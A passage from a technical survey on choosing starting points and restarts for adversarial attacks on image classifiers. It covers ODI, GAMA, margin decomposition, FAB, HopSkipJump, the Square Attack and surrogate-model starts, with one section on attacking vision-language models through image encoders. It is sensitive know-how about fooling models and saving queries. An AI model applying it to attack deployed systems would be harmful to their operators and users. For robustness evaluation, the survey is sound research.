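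ODI therefore helps less when an evaluation already uses many target classes. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, MultiTargeted reached 53.07% with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, and a tuned attack with ODI reached 53.01%, a difference of six images in 10,000. The attack with ODI took about 3,200 steps per image instead of 180,000, but it also used its own schedule of step sizes, so the starting points may not account for all of the saving. With few restarts, covering the classes one at a time works less well. In the 500-step experiment of Liu and colleagues, a version of MultiTargeted that used three target classes left feature scattering at 50.92%, compared with 38.56% for ODI.

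A very large number of uniform restarts can also make up for poor starting points, as the tuned attacks on the MNIST challenge network showed.

### Directions that don't help

A single run from an ODI start can be weaker than one from uniform noise. Tashiro and colleagues noticed this in some of their restart curves and explained that a random direction sometimes leads PGD to a poor local maximum. After a few restarts, at least one direction is usually useful.

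Suppose uniform starts always break 50 images in a test set and never break ten others. ODI breaks each of the 50 with probability 0.95 per restart and each of the ten with probability 0.2. With one restart, uniform starts break 50 images and ODI breaks 49.5 on average. With two restarts, uniform starts still break 50, while ODI averages 53.5. An evaluator who can run the attack only once may therefore do better without ODI.

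Some class weights seem to waste computation. If the correct class draws the largest weight, ODI favors it over every other class and may start the attack where the model is more confident of the right answer. The correct class draws the largest weight in one restart in ten with ten classes, but in half of restarts with two. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this concern and thought it could be serious for models with few classes. Part of each draw also has no effect on the prediction, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. With ten classes, this component common to all the weights makes up on average a tenth of the weight vector's squared length.

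To find out which directions succeed, Liu and colleagues ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defenses and averaged the class weights of the successful restarts. On most models, the correct class had a negative average weight and the class that the model wrongly chose had a positive one, as one would expect from the reviewer's concern. On a few, including feature scattering, both were positive. On one model, trained with a method called manifold regularization, the correct class had a positive average weight and the wrong class a negative one, so starting by making the model more confident in the correct class helped the attack.

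The one-dimensional example from the first section shows how this is possible. From δ = 0, the loss rises to the left, toward a peak where the model makes no error. Taking two steps of size 8 that lower the loss leads right, to δ = 8, and from there PGD climbs to the adversarial peak at 6.

Liu and colleagues designed an attack that learns its directions from earlier restarts because of the pattern in the average weights. When they reversed the learned directions, robust accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.37 points higher than with random directions on seven of the 11 defenses. On the other four, which included feature scattering and manifold regularization, it was 2 to 15 points higher, so the choice of direction matters much more on such models.

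### Dependence on the gradient

Like PGD, ODI needs informative gradients. If the logits are constant around x₀, the gradient of their weighted sum is zero and ODI does not move the image, so the start is the same as with ordinary uniform noise. ODI can still work when only the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, because it differentiates the logits directly.

ODI's effectiveness against gradient masking varies widely. It broke Fu and colleagues' label-smoothing model almost completely, but in Liu and colleagues' test it left the accuracy of four defenses far above the AutoAttack result.

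| Defense | Uniform starts | ODI | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.62% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.04% | 43.15% | 34.22% |
| Interpolation training | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% |
| Manifold regularization | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% |

A large drop in measured robustness from uniform starts to ODI suggests that the true robustness may be lower still. ODI gained more than about two points over uniform starts on five models, including all four on which it fell more than one point short of AutoAttack.

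Masking may also explain a case in which ODI made an attack worse. On the MNIST challenge network, a targeted ℓ2 attack that searches for the smallest adversarial change found changes averaging 2.96 in length from random starts and 3.40 from ODI starts. Tashiro and colleagues suspect masking because Mądry and colleagues had already found that ℓ2 gradient attacks overestimate this network's robustness.

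### Later alternatives

Some later attacks try to vary the search itself, so that it depends less on where it begins. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) changes the direction in which Auto-PGD moves. At each step, the attack adds a multiple of the previous direction to the current gradient and takes the signs of the result. The multiple depends on how the gradient has just changed and can be negative. The search points move further than in Auto-PGD, and the wrong class with the largest logit changes more often during the run.

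*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares one run of its attack from the center of the ball with five restarts of Auto-PGD, four of them from uniform starts. The single run did at least as well on about three-quarters of 64 robust models. On one model, it took 7 minutes and the five restarts took 22. The gains in success rate were small, at most half a percentage point on the 17 CIFAR-100 models. The paper presents this as an advantage over ODI, which needs several restarts to produce diverse outputs. But the Auto-PGD restarts used mostly uniform starts, so the comparison doesn't show that the attack would beat five restarts with ODI. Changing the loss can also make the starting point matter less, as *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) found for its own attack.

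In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network called SPARK to produce starting points for attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attacker cannot see inside the model, so the attack changes a source image until several other image encoders represent it much like a chosen target image. After training on 50,400 pairs of source and target images, SPARK produces a starting change for a new pair in four passes, without computing any gradients.

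One attack succeeded 63.4% of the time after 50 gradient steps from SPARK's starts, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps from random ones. When both kinds of start were given 300 steps, SPARK's raised the success rates of three attacks by 7.4, 11.4 and 15.3 percentage points, averaged over six models. The improvement was similar for kinds of image that were not in SPARK's training data. Unlike SPARK, which aims each start at one known target, ODI needs no training and spreads its starts over many directions. For another kind of black-box attack, *GuidedRay* (2026) found that runs with more diverse starting directions tended to find a start more often.

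AutoAttack does not include ODI, so evaluations built on its components usually run without it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, uses two versions of Auto-PGD and a random search called Square Attack, with 40 steps instead of the default 100 to save computation. It justifies the shorter runs by noting that further steps rarely break the remaining images. The 500-step results of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this, but they also show that a different start can break some of the images that more steps do not.

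## Starting points chosen from earlier runs or a different loss

ODI draws new random class weights for every restart, regardless of earlier results. Other attacks choose the starting point of the main search more deliberately, either by recording which directions have already worked against the model or by optimizing a different loss in the first part of each run.

### Directions learned from earlier restarts

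Liu and colleagues built their attack around adaptive direction initialization. The first restarts use ordinary ODI. When one of them finds an adversarial example, the attack records the class weights used for that start. It then checks whether successful starts tended to raise or lower the logit of the correct class. Later restarts favor the sign that worked for the correct class's weight and still draw most of the other weights at random. The attack pools results from all images to set one preference for the whole model. It can therefore adapt to defenses like manifold regularization, where the usual direction is wrong.

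Liu and colleagues tested the complete attack on nearly 50 models and reached lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack with about a tenth of the iterations. The attack needs fewer iterations partly because of its starting points and partly because it stops attacking images that look hard to break. Their experiment with reversed directions better isolates the effect of the starting point, and the direction made much difference on only four of 11 defenses. But that experiment measures the harm from a bad direction, which may differ from the benefit of a good one.

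SPARK, the network described in the previous section, also learns its starts, but before the evaluation begins.

### One term of the loss at a time

An attack on the margin loss can get stuck when the slopes of the two logits cancel. Suppose an attack may change an image along one direction by δ, which lies between −8 and 8. The wrong logit is 1 + δ/2. The correct logit is 3 + δ/2 up to δ = 4, and 7 − δ/2 beyond that. The margin is then −2 up to δ = 4 and δ − 6 beyond that, so the model errs only when δ is above 6.

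At δ = 0 both logits rise at the same rate, so the margin has no slope and PGD does not move. PGD fails in the same way from starting points in three-quarters of the interval. If the attack first maximizes the wrong logit alone, with a step size of 2, it moves from 0 to 6 in three steps. The margin has a slope at 6, so PGD on the full margin then continues to 8, which is an adversarial example. If the attack had lowered the correct logit first, it would have moved left to −8, where the margin is still flat.

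In each run, the margin decomposition attack of Ma and colleagues first optimizes one of the margin's two terms, then continues from the resulting point with the whole margin. It alternates between the terms across restarts, since starting with either one may not help. Ma and colleagues designed the attack for what they call imbalanced gradients, where one term has a much larger gradient than the other. A sign step uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so if the two terms' gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the smaller one has no effect.

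They examined 24 defenses and found some imbalance in 11. On those 11, their attack reduced robust accuracy by over one point more than the best other single attack did. This compares complete attacks, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the first stage.

An attack that changes its loss partway through a run should keep any adversarial example it finds before the run ends. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last point of a run even when an earlier point had fooled the model.

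### A guiding term that fades out

In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues add a temporary term to the loss. Their attack, GAMA, maximizes

max q_j(z) − q_c(z) + λ‖q(z) − q(x)‖²,

where q(z) is the list of class probabilities for the changed image z, q(x) is the list for the clean image, c is the correct class and the maximum is over the wrong classes j. The first two terms are the margin between probabilities. The third rewards any change in the model's output. On CIFAR-10, λ starts at 50 and falls steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps.

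The gradient of the guiding term is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class probabilities. The weight for class j is 2λ(q_j(z) − q_j(x)), so it depends on how far that probability has already moved. ODI also follows the gradient of a weighted sum of class scores, but it draws the weights at random.

Suppose the clean probabilities are 0.70 for the correct class and 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 for the others. After the random start they are 0.66, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.03. The margin alone gives weights of −1, 1, 0 and 0, which push toward the second class. With λ = 50, the guiding term adds −4, 0, 5 and −1, for a total of −5, 1, 5 and −1. The attack then pushes mainly toward the third class, whose probability rose most after the random start.

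GAMA's guiding weights are all zero at the clean image, so its guiding term has no effect there. The attack therefore starts at a random corner of the perturbation ball. Sriramanan and colleagues prefer corners to uniform noise because corners are farther from the clean image, and they expect gradients to be more reliable at that distance.

### Why a changing loss resembles a better start

From step 26 onward, GAMA is an ordinary attack on the margin that starts where the first 25 steps ended. The same description fits ODI, which takes two preliminary steps, and margin decomposition.

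The idea comes from graduated optimization, which solves an easy version of a problem first and uses the answer as the starting point for a harder version. In *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) make the easy version by replacing each value of the function with its average over a surrounding ball. They optimize this smoothed function, halve the ball's radius and continue from the point they reached.

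Smoothing the loss helps in the one-dimensional example from the first section. The loss there has a harmless peak at δ = −4 and an adversarial one at δ = 6, and PGD from the clean image goes left to the harmless peak. Averaging the loss over a distance of 5 on either side of each point gives a slope at δ = 0 of (0 − (−1.5))/10 = 0.15, because the original loss is 0 at δ = 5 and −1.5 at δ = −5. The smoothed loss therefore rises to the right. Three steps of size 1 on the smoothed loss bring the attack to δ = 3, and from there ordinary PGD on the original loss reaches the adversarial peak.

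Hazan and colleagues prove that their method gets as close as desired to the global optimum under two conditions. The optimum must move by no more than half the smoothing radius whenever that radius is halved, and each smoothed function must be strongly curved around its optimum. An image classifier's loss need not satisfy either condition. GAMA also does not average the loss over a ball, so the proof helps explain the idea behind the attack but does not guarantee that the attack will get close to the global optimum.

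### What the guided attack gained

Sriramanan and colleagues tested GAMA on ten CIFAR-10 models, including one of their own. Robust accuracy was 2.1 to 5.4 points lower under a single 100-step run of GAMA than under 100 steps of PGD. It was also 0.75 to 2.8 points lower on every model than under five restarts of Auto-PGD with its scaled margin loss. Four more restarts of GAMA lowered accuracy by only another 0.12 to 0.35 points.

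MultiTargeted, with one run for each of five wrong classes, came within about 0.2 points of five GAMA restarts on all ten models. Much of the guiding term's benefit may therefore come from choosing a better wrong class. The term does not fully replace explicit targets, since a version of GAMA that also targeted five classes was slightly stronger on every model.

An ablation on a TRADES model separates some of the changes. The table gives robust accuracy after 100 steps per run.

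| Attack | One run | Five restarts |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the cross-entropy | 55.61% | 55.27% |
| PGD on the margin between logits | 54.19% | 54.07% |
| PGD on the margin between probabilities | 53.94% | 53.80% |
| The same with the guiding term | 53.73% | 53.54% |
| Full GAMA attack | 53.29% | 53.17% |

On this model, 1.67 of the 2.32 points gained in a single run came from replacing the cross-entropy with a margin loss that stayed in place for the whole run. The guiding term added 0.21, and the remaining 0.44 seem to come from the random corner start, which Sriramanan and colleagues credit with improving the 100-step attack. Four extra restarts on the cross-entropy gained 0.34 points, about a fifth of the gain from switching to the margin.

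A second version of GAMA uses the Frank–Wolfe method to reduce the direct influence of the starting point. Each step mixes the current change with a corner of the ball chosen from the gradient's signs. With equal weights, the starting noise makes up less than a thousandth of the total change after ten steps, though it still affects the result through the gradients it led to. In ten-step attacks on the TRADES model, this version was stronger than the PGD version, leaving 54.27% accuracy instead of 54.95%.

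In the paper's largest restart experiment, Sriramanan and colleagues tested a defense they had trained with their own guided attack. They ran 50-step PGD from random starts until accuracy stopped falling.

| Dataset | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | GAMA, one run | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.20% | 52.10% (1,000 restarts) | 47.76% | 47.30% |
| ImageNet-100 | 38.70% | 38.30% (500 restarts) | 29.30% | 28.92% |
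| MNIST | 95.46% | 92.20% (1,000 restarts) | 92.96% | 90.62% |

The PGD figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 (a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes) come from 1,000 images, so they are not exactly comparable with the others, but sampling error is too small to explain gaps of four and nine points. Sriramanan and colleagues took the small effect of restarts as a sign that the model did not mask its gradients. But on two of the three datasets, their own guided attack found many adversarial examples that plain PGD had missed. On MNIST, a thousand random starts were more effective than one guided run.

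### Variety during the run

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes switching between losses during a run and attributes the success of both GAMA and margin decomposition to such a switch. Its method did better than the same attack with a single loss across 25 defenses and three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also outperformed GAMA, margin decomposition and Auto-PGD. Alternating between losses worked better than maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the losses, which suggests that switching itself helps, possibly by spreading the search over more of the ball. The experiments vary the loss, so they don't measure the value of a better initial point.

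The conjugate-gradient attack of Yamamura and colleagues keeps one loss and varies the direction of its steps. On most of the robust models they tested, it found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD in fewer iterations. They also defined a diversity index to measure how widely a run searches. For a given distance threshold, they link every pair of search points closer than that threshold and calculate how tightly the linked points cluster. The index is the average lack of clustering over all thresholds from zero to the width of the ball.

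With only three points, the index is the longest distance between any two of them divided by the largest possible distance. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the largest possible distance is 3.48, between opposite corners of the box. Three points with a longest distance of 1.74 would have an index of 0.5, and three points within 0.35 of each other would have an index of at most 0.1.

The index measures distances between images, but images from uniform random starts can be far apart while the model's outputs for them are almost the same. A high value is therefore more convincing when the leading wrong class also changes during the run, as it did in Yamamura and colleagues' experiments. Their comparison changes every step of the attack, so it does not isolate the effect of the starting point either.

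Differences between implementations can be larger than any of these gains. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, gave each attack the same number of forward and backward passes and scored it by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A fair test of a new start should therefore compare it with the old one in the same code, with the same loss and total number of steps.

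### Unfamiliar defenses

Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers have tuned existing attacks and their settings on existing defenses, so these attacks have a good chance of working poorly on a new one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes all 98 robust models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard as adversarially trained, so starting points tuned on that leaderboard may suit only that family of defenses.

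Using plain PGD alone can overstate robustness and change how models rank. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports results for recent ImageNet classifiers. In its 2026 measurements, eleven of them had accuracy 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. One model led another by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 under AutoAttack. These gaps reflect differences in loss and search method as well as in starting points.

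An attack can learn the wrong directions even within a single test set, because it learns them from images it has already broken and then applies them to the rest. Suppose that for most of the remaining images, a start that lowers the correct logit succeeds with probability 0.2 and one that raises it succeeds with probability 0.04, while for a minority these probabilities are reversed. If the early successes resembled the majority, the attack will learn to lower the correct logit. The table gives the chance that an image survives ten more restarts.

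| Starts | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| All learned | 10.7% | 66.5% |
| Five learned, five random | 17.3% | 43.0% |
| All random | 27.9% | 27.9% |

Learned starts break the most images overall if the minority makes up less than about 22% of the remaining images. The mixture is best between 22% and 41%, and random starts are best above that. An evaluator does not know this share in advance, so keeping some random starts is a sensible precaution that loses little when the learned direction is right.

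Random starts do not help much if the loss is wrong for the defense. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and a scaled margin, on 100 images per model. Defensive distillation, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy numerically useless, kept 99% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against the scaled margin attack. The scaled margin was the weaker choice against a defense that also rejects suspicious images, which kept 68% accuracy against it and 3% against cross-entropy. They recommend changing the loss when a search gets stuck in a region without errors, but acknowledge that this is hard to automate.

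Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defenses and concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. One defense classified an image by finding which class's fixed vector was nearest. Standard attacks left it with 24% accuracy, and rescaling its logits reduced this to 18%. Using a loss that directly measured the distance to each class vector reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

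Tramèr and colleagues still found repeated random starts useful in some of their attacks. They note that using several random starts per image can raise an attack's success rate by 10% or more. Against a defense that combines several networks, they used five random starts for each of nine target classes and kept any adversarial example found at any point. Accuracy fell from just under 20% to under 5%, although their figures do not separate the effect of the starts from that of the targets.

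Gradient-free attacks provide another safeguard. On an MNIST model trained with Wong's fast method, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 79.66%, while GAMA reduced it only to 87.27%, even with special settings for MNIST.

An evaluator can also check whether a chosen attack suits a new defense before trusting its result. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose planting adversarial examples for the attack to find:

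1. Sample points well inside the perturbation ball around a test image, and others on its boundary.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new two-class layer, trained to separate the inner points from the boundary points.
3. Discard the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly. Otherwise, every sampled boundary point is now an adversarial example.
4. Run the original attack on the modified model, and compare its success rate with that of a similar number of random guesses.

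An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen defenses failed. One attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed an error in its code and raised its steps from 20 to 75, it succeeded every time, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so a good score does not prove that an attack is strong enough. The test also does not fully suit starts based on class weights. Because the modified model has only two classes, the test cannot show whether an attack would choose the right target class among ten or a thousand.

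## Starting points for minimum-norm and black-box attacks

PGD and its relatives search a perturbation ball of fixed radius. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient attacks, calls them fixed-budget attacks and contrasts them with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the closest input that the model gets wrong. A minimum-norm attack may start well outside the ball the evaluator cares about. Black-box attacks rely only on the model's outputs and must query the model for each one, so a poor start wastes queries as well as computing time.

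### Restarts when the aim is the smallest change

Each run of a minimum-norm attack returns a distance, and the evaluator keeps the shortest from several runs. A run succeeds at a given radius if its distance is no larger than that radius, so the chance of success depends on the radius. Suppose one run finds a change of 0.5 or less half the time, and of 0.3 or less a tenth of the time. The chance that ten runs all miss is then 0.1% at radius 0.5 but 35% at 0.3, so extra restarts matter most near the smallest change that works.

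An attack can also use the shortest distance found so far to choose its next starting point. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) lists multiple starting points among the features of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attack draws them uniformly from a ball around the original image, with that distance as the radius. Nearly all such points lie close to the ball's surface, so a new run starts about as far from the image as the adversarial example it has to improve on.

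*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, which starts its first run at the original image. At each step, FAB approximates the model as linear, finds the nearest decision boundary under that approximation and moves to it or slightly past it, with a bias toward the original image. If the model misclassifies the new point, FAB records the point's distance from the original, moves a tenth of the way back and continues.

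Each later run starts in a random direction at distance min(u, ε)/2, where u is the best distance so far and ε is a limit set by the evaluator. With ε = 0.5, if the first run finds nothing, the second starts at 0.25. If the second finds a change of 0.40, the third starts at 0.20. The runs are not independent, because a success in one can bring later starts closer to the original input.

Croce and Hein tested FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five radii each. The table gives average robust accuracy. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

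| Distance | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 46.07% | 46.18% | 45.47% |
| ℓ2 | 44.94% | 36.41% | 35.57% |
| ℓ1 | 49.51% | 33.26% | 29.46% |

The 90 extra restarts lowered the average by less than a point for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but made more difference in the worst cases. With ten restarts, FAB's result was above the best attack's by up to 8.4 points for ℓ2 and 21.8 points for ℓ1. With 100 restarts, both gaps were at most 1.6 points. For ℓ∞, the largest gap shrank only from 20.3 to 17.1 points, so closing it on that model would take something other than more random starts.

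PGD does worse than FAB for ℓ2 and ℓ1 partly because of one MNIST model that masks its gradients. On a subset of ImageNet, where both attacks had ten restarts, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. One set of FAB runs gives robust accuracy at every radius, while PGD needs a new set for each.

Standard FAB needs the gradients of all the logits at every step, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes. For such models, Croce and Hein propose a version that, like MultiTargeted, aims each restart at a different wrong class. It picks the classes in order of the model's scores.

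### Starting from a misclassified input

Decision-based attacks see only the predicted label. At the original image, they cannot tell which small changes bring it closer to being misclassified, because all of them produce the same label. They therefore start from an input that the model already misclassifies and try to reduce its distance from the original image. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference in starting point to distinguish decision-based attacks from score-based attacks, which see the class scores and can start from a correctly classified image.

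The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first decision-based attack to work on large image models. In an untargeted attack it draws every pixel uniformly from the full range of values, and draws again if the model happens to give the correct label. In a targeted attack it starts from a real image of the target class. It then repeats two moves:

1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance from the original image constant.
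2. If the model still errs, take a small step toward the original, and keep it only if the model errs there too.

The attack's result depended little on the starting noise. Ten runs on one image ended at two different minima, at similar distances from the original. But on an ImageNet network, the attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

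HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than earlier attacks that see only the model's predicted label. The attack (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019, *HopSkipJumpAttack*) starts from a misclassified image and uses binary search between it and the original image to find a point on the decision boundary. It then queries random points around the boundary point and averages the directions to them, flipping the sign of each direction that leads to a correctly classified point. This average estimates the direction that leads deeper into the misclassified region. The attack takes a step in that direction, searches back toward the original image to find the boundary again, and repeats.

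For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues start from a blend of the original image and uniform noise, and raise the share of noise until the model misclassifies the result. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a CIFAR-10 image of pure noise is at an ℓ2 distance of about 16 from a uniformly gray image and about 32 from an all-black or all-white one. If a 10% share of noise is enough, the starting point is 1.6 to 3.2 from the original. A binary search from pure noise would search the same line, but it could stop at a more distant crossing if the line crosses the decision boundary several times.

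Noise is a poor start for a targeted attack because it rarely belongs to the class the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues instead start from a random image of the target class. After 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, the median ℓ2 distance was 2.53 for targeted attacks and 0.56 for untargeted ones. Reaching a chosen class is harder from any start, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting image. Still, Chen and colleagues warn that an arbitrary starting image may trap the attack in a bad local minimum, and they leave finding a better one to future work.

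One improvement is to start from the nearest suitable image. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) does this in a white-box attack that also starts from a misclassified input. The attack takes the closest image that the model puts in another class, or in the target class, and uses up to ten steps of binary search to reach the boundary. It then follows the boundary toward the original image, using the model's gradients. The attack could also start from noise or the result of another attack.

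This route helps because gradients tend to be more reliable near the boundary than around the original image. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which is known to mislead ℓ2 gradient attacks, the attack needed a median change of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On their CIFAR-10 network the two attacks were almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.75. The attack became about 4% worse with one setting instead of eight, and 15% to 19% worse when the repetitions were also cut from five to one.

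### The Square Attack's striped start

The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the model's scores but not its gradients. It changes a random square of the image at each step and keeps the change if the loss improves. Because the scores can show progress before the model misclassifies the image, the ℓ∞ version of the attack can start inside the perturbation ball.

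That start consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, every color channel moves by +ε or −ε, chosen at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues use stripes because they found that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, are particularly sensitive to them.

A linear approximation shows when stripes should work better than a random corner of the ball. Both move every pixel value by ε, so they are equally far from the original image. A random corner of a CIFAR-10 image uses 3,072 independent signs, while the stripes use only 96, one for each column and channel, so the 32 pixel values that share a sign move together. Stripes shift the model's output about as much as a random corner does if the gradients of those 32 values are unrelated, and typically √32, or about 5.7, times as much if the gradients are all equal.

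Zheng and colleagues found that the Square Attack performed best among the score-based random searches they tested, though that result reflects the whole attack and not just its starting point.

### Starting points from a surrogate model

An attacker who has a model similar to the target can run a white-box attack on it and try the result on the target. If that fails, the changed image may still be a better starting point than the original. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) tested this by running PGD on a group of surrogate models, then starting score-based attacks on the target from the resulting images. The table gives results for NES, which estimates the gradient from the scores of random nearby points. Attacks on ordinary models had to produce a chosen, unlikely class, while any error counted as success on the robust model.

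| Target model | Surrogate examples that worked at once | Queries per success, original start | Queries per success, surrogate start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.8% | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10.1% | 7,371 | 7,317 |

Much of the reduction in queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from images that needed only one query. With those images excluded, the surrogate start still reduced queries from 8,254 to 3,376 on MNIST, from 1,632 to 934 on CIFAR-10 and from 19,030 to 14,939 on ImageNet. On the adversarially trained model, it made almost no difference (9,932 against 9,977 queries).

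The surrogates for that model had been ordinary networks. With two adversarially trained surrogates instead, 40.7% of the examples worked at once, and the total saving for NES rose from 0.7% to 32.1%. The robust surrogates did worse than ordinary ones against an ordinary target. When all five surrogates were combined, only 9.5% of the examples worked on the robust target. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* suggests that the PGD attack concentrated on the ordinary surrogates because they were easier to fool.

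An adversarial example made on a surrogate model can start a decision-based attack only if the target model also misclassifies it. The example does not have to lie within the desired radius, so the attacker can allow a larger perturbation on the surrogate and then reduce it on the target. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* predicts that surrogate starts will help when only labels are available, but in all its experiments the attacker had the target's full prediction scores.

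### Random output directions from a surrogate

Tashiro and colleagues instead use a surrogate to choose directions to try on the target. These output-diversified directions are gradients of randomly weighted sums of the surrogate's logits. They replace the random noise that a black-box search would otherwise test, and they strongly affect at least one similar model.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reran one of these attacks, ODS-RGF, in Tashiro and colleagues' setting with four surrogates. ODS-RGF estimates the target's gradient from small steps along the surrogate directions. It needed an average of 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images. The Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, needed an average of 2,317 queries and succeeded on all of them.

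Suya and colleagues then tried a simpler use of the same surrogates. They first attacked the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only on the images for which the resulting examples failed on the target. This also succeeded on every image and needed 117 queries on average. That average would result if 95% of images took one query and the rest took the usual 2,317. The comparison therefore favors trying surrogate examples first, but it gives little evidence about which directions are best for the remaining images.

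A surrogate can be less similar to the target if the attacker takes only a search direction from it, not a ready-made adversarial example, because a direction doesn't have to cross the target's decision boundary. It only has to change the target's output more than noise would. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* found that surrogate and target gradients were almost perpendicular on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and saw no evidence that the surrogate gradients could guide the search. But for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the cosine between a random direction and the target's gradient is typically about 0.0026. A surrogate direction with a cosine of 0.05 would still look almost perpendicular, yet a step along it would change the output about 19 times as much as a random step of the same size.

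This helps explain why Tashiro and colleagues' directions can transfer even from a surrogate trained on different classes. The two models must respond to some of the same image features, but they can have different labels. The results with ordinary and robust surrogates suggest that a difference in training method may be a bigger obstacle, although those experiments tested starting points, not output-diversified directions.

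Zheng and colleagues also found surrogates useful across a wider range of attacks. They tested 29 query-based attacks, and the best decision-based and score-based methods both combined surrogate information with queries to the target.

### When to restart and when to continue

In a white-box evaluation, a restart uses only computing time. A black-box attacker may also face fees, rate limits or a system that flags many similar queries. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute for Google's image service. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours for one image, and ten restarts would take more than four and a half days.

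Finding a new starting point usually takes few queries compared with the rest of the attack. Chen and colleagues' formula gives about 18 queries for HopSkipJump's first binary search on a CIFAR-10 image, while the first direction estimate takes 100. Later estimates use 100√t queries at step t, because the attack needs more precision as it approaches a minimum. If we count only these estimates, 20,000 queries allow about 44 steps in one run, or about 17 steps in each of four shorter runs, which all have to repeat the early descent.

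The median ℓ2 distances that Chen and colleagues report show how much the later queries gain.

| Network and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On MNIST, four runs of 5,000 queries would match one run of 20,000 only if the best of the four found a change about 11% smaller than the median short run does. On ImageNet, the change would have to be 63% smaller for untargeted attacks and 72% smaller for targeted ones. A single long run is therefore probably better on ImageNet, while restarts might work better on MNIST. But these medians are taken across different images, so they don't show how much repeated runs on one image vary.

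As a compromise, the attacker can run a binary search for the boundary from several starting images and continue from the closest boundary point. On ImageNet, each search takes about 26 queries, so checking ten images of the target class takes about 260, or 1% of a 25,000-query limit. The closest point may still lead to a poor minimum, but the check avoids using the whole limit on an obviously distant start.

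For an attack with a fixed radius, whether to continue a run or restart it depends on which is more likely to succeed in the next batch of queries. Suppose that on a particular image, 30% of runs succeed within 1,000 queries and another 25% succeed between 1,000 and 2,000. A run that fails in the first 1,000 queries then has a 25/70, or 36%, chance of succeeding in the next 1,000, compared with 30% for a new run, so continuing is better. If only 10% of runs succeeded between 1,000 and 2,000 queries, the chance would be 14%, and restarting would be better. Averages over a whole test set can mislead, because the images on which the first 1,000 queries fail tend to be harder to attack.

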